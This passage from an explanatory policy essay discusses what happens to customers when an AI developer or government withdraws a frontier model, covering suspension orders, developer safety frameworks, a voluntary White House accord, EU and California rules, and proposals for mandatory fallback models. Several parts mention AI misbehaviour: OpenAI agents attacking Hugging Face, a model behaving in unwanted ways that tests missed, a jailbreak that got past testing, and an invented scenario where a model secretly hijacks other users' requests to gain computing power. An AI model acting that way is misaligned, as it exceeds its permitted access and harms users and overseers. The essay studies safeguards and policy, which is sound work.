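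In its account of the June order, Anthropic mentions no transition period or arrangement for customers. Customers had a substitute only because the order did not cover older models.

After the government lifted the order, Anthropic added that the legal process it wanted for such decisions should give cyber defenders and others certainty about their access to powerful models. This proposal addresses customers' needs more closely than the order did, though a developer could provide that certainty by keeping a substitute or just by giving more warning.

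Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the model and its safeguards before release. If they find a serious problem then, no customer has to switch back to an older model. These tests could still miss a jailbreak, as thousands of hours of testing did with Fable 5.

In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the government has not published the resulting rules. Customers therefore cannot check whether the rules provide for a withdrawal or how much warning they would get.

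### Developers' own frameworks

Developers can withdraw their models without an order, and their notice terms usually make an exception for safety. They also publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. Both requirements are based on risk and do not take into account customers' need for a substitute.

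Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training: its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

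In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing its staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model had behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It concluded that developers need to test models before release and need "the ability to intervene, pause, or roll back" afterward.

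Few people lost access in that case, and the company that paused the model was also its only user. The developer of a public model can decide to roll it back, but each customer then has to make its own software work again. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends that developers prepare for model shutdown by setting thresholds for action and continuously logging and monitoring their models. These measures help a developer decide when to act, but customers would still have to find a substitute.

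### Whether anyone must keep an earlier model available

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
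- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

None of the four steps requires a company to keep an earlier model available. The internal team and the board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems they find, and withdrawing a model might be one way to do that. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a common auditor or testing method. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, but a law limited to these steps would not require companies to keep a fallback model.

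The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary. Providers may use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they may show this another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It covers the harm a model might do, so a duty to keep customers supplied would be out of place there.

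The chapter could even discourage a company from keeping old models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that a model should be evaluated throughout its life, that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work, and that adequate protection will often have to be at least state of the art. An old model with systemic risk would therefore need continuing attention even if hardly anyone used it. This is reasonable for safety, since customers may need to return to the model quickly, but it makes a fallback more expensive to maintain.

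California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to keep earlier models in service. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, combines elements of the EU code and the California act in its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer. Its headings include monitoring after release, outside assessors, updated reports on each model, and responsibility for risk. A developer could do all of this well and still leave its customers with no earlier model to return to.

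Anthropic's promises to the US government after the Fable 5 suspension also don't commit it to keeping a predecessor in service. They cover early testing, sharing information about jailbreaks, joint research and a common industry standard. Anthropic has separately promised to preserve weights, but that promise covers only storage.

### What customers have to do

Because developers have no general duty to keep a replacement ready, customers mostly have to arrange their own. After the suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that might call one of the two models, directly or through another supplier, and disable or reroute it. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model replaced it, and to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

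Some companies cannot reroute at once. The firm recommends checking whether internal policies, promises to clients, limits on data use, validation procedures or industry regulations require a review of the new model. A hospital that must validate models before using them with patients could not rely on software that switches automatically, unless it had already validated the older model. It would make sense to finish that review while both models are running. Even if the hospital had used the older model a month before, it would still need to check that the approval had not lapsed.

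The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan the move and test the plan. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. These rules would probably cover a model that a bank uses through an API to screen payments.

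The transition period would be useless if a government had forbidden the supplier to run the model. Exit plans also tend to focus on leaving a supplier, but after a withdrawal the quickest substitute may be an older model from the same supplier. A bank that depends heavily on one AI company would need both an exit plan and an older model to fall back on, because the older model is no help if the company fails. The rules bind the bank, so the AI company can still retire the older model whenever its terms allow.

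Contracts with developers could fill part of the gap, but they can also make withdrawal harder, because many service contracts guarantee that a system will be available for a minimum percentage of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, so that a developer isn't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model. They suggest that individual subscribers might get credit for the lost time and commercial customers might get money for their losses. They also point out that a contract requiring customers to keep a backup can protect the developer from liability without protecting anyone else, since a customer's backup may be poor or missing.

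### Proposals for a planned fallback

The 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues places much of the responsibility on customers. Developers would require them to maintain fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes work. Developers would also sort customers in advance so they could contact the safety-critical ones first in an emergency. If a withdrawal affected critical infrastructure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA might coordinate the move to backup systems.

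Governments could require AI developers by law to plan for a model's withdrawal. The framework by O'Brien and colleagues cites American rules that require applicants for nuclear plant licenses to submit emergency plans and chemical plants to submit security plans. A similar rule for AI could require developers to show which model would replace each one they sell, how quickly, and for which customers. The framework leaves for further research how regulators could use their existing powers to require fallbacks in high-risk industries.

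A stricter rule would require developers to keep the older model itself in service, for example for 180 days after each new release. Anthropic's guarantee of a year would already satisfy this for Opus, because recent versions have come out no more than 70 days apart. OpenAI would have broken the rule in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. The rule would therefore place little burden on some companies at their present pace of releases, while preventing the most abrupt changes.

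The cost would be greater for a small developer, or for a company that releases models very often. At $48 an hour, running one copy of a one-terabyte model costs about $420,000 a year. A large company can afford to keep one copy ready, but keeping enough copies to serve every customer at once would cost many times more. A rule would have to specify which it required, because with only one copy ready, most customers would have to wait while the developer started others.

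A company that withdraws its model may also lose customers to a less careful competitor, whether or not it has a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share such losses through a mutual fund. Shipowners do something similar through protection and indemnity clubs, which insure members against large claims.

A duty to supply a substitute could also delay an urgent withdrawal. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of its answers are unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five, the security team works out that something is hijacking requests, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. The company does not return customers to any earlier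 model until it has checked whether those models could do the same thing.

If the law had required a working substitute before the shutdown, the team would have had to wait or move customers to a model that might be just as dangerous. The duty therefore has to apply before an emergency, when a developer would prepare and test an older model as a fallback. The developer could still withdraw a model without offering the fallback if it had reason to suspect that the fallback was dangerous too. Regulators could later review whether the suspicion was reasonable, which would discourage companies from using the exception to save money.

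A dependable fallback might also make developers less careful before release, because mistakes would be easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition already pushes companies to play down risks and rely too much on corrections after release. They still regard thorough testing before release as the best protection, because a fallback cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as the spread of a pathogen design.
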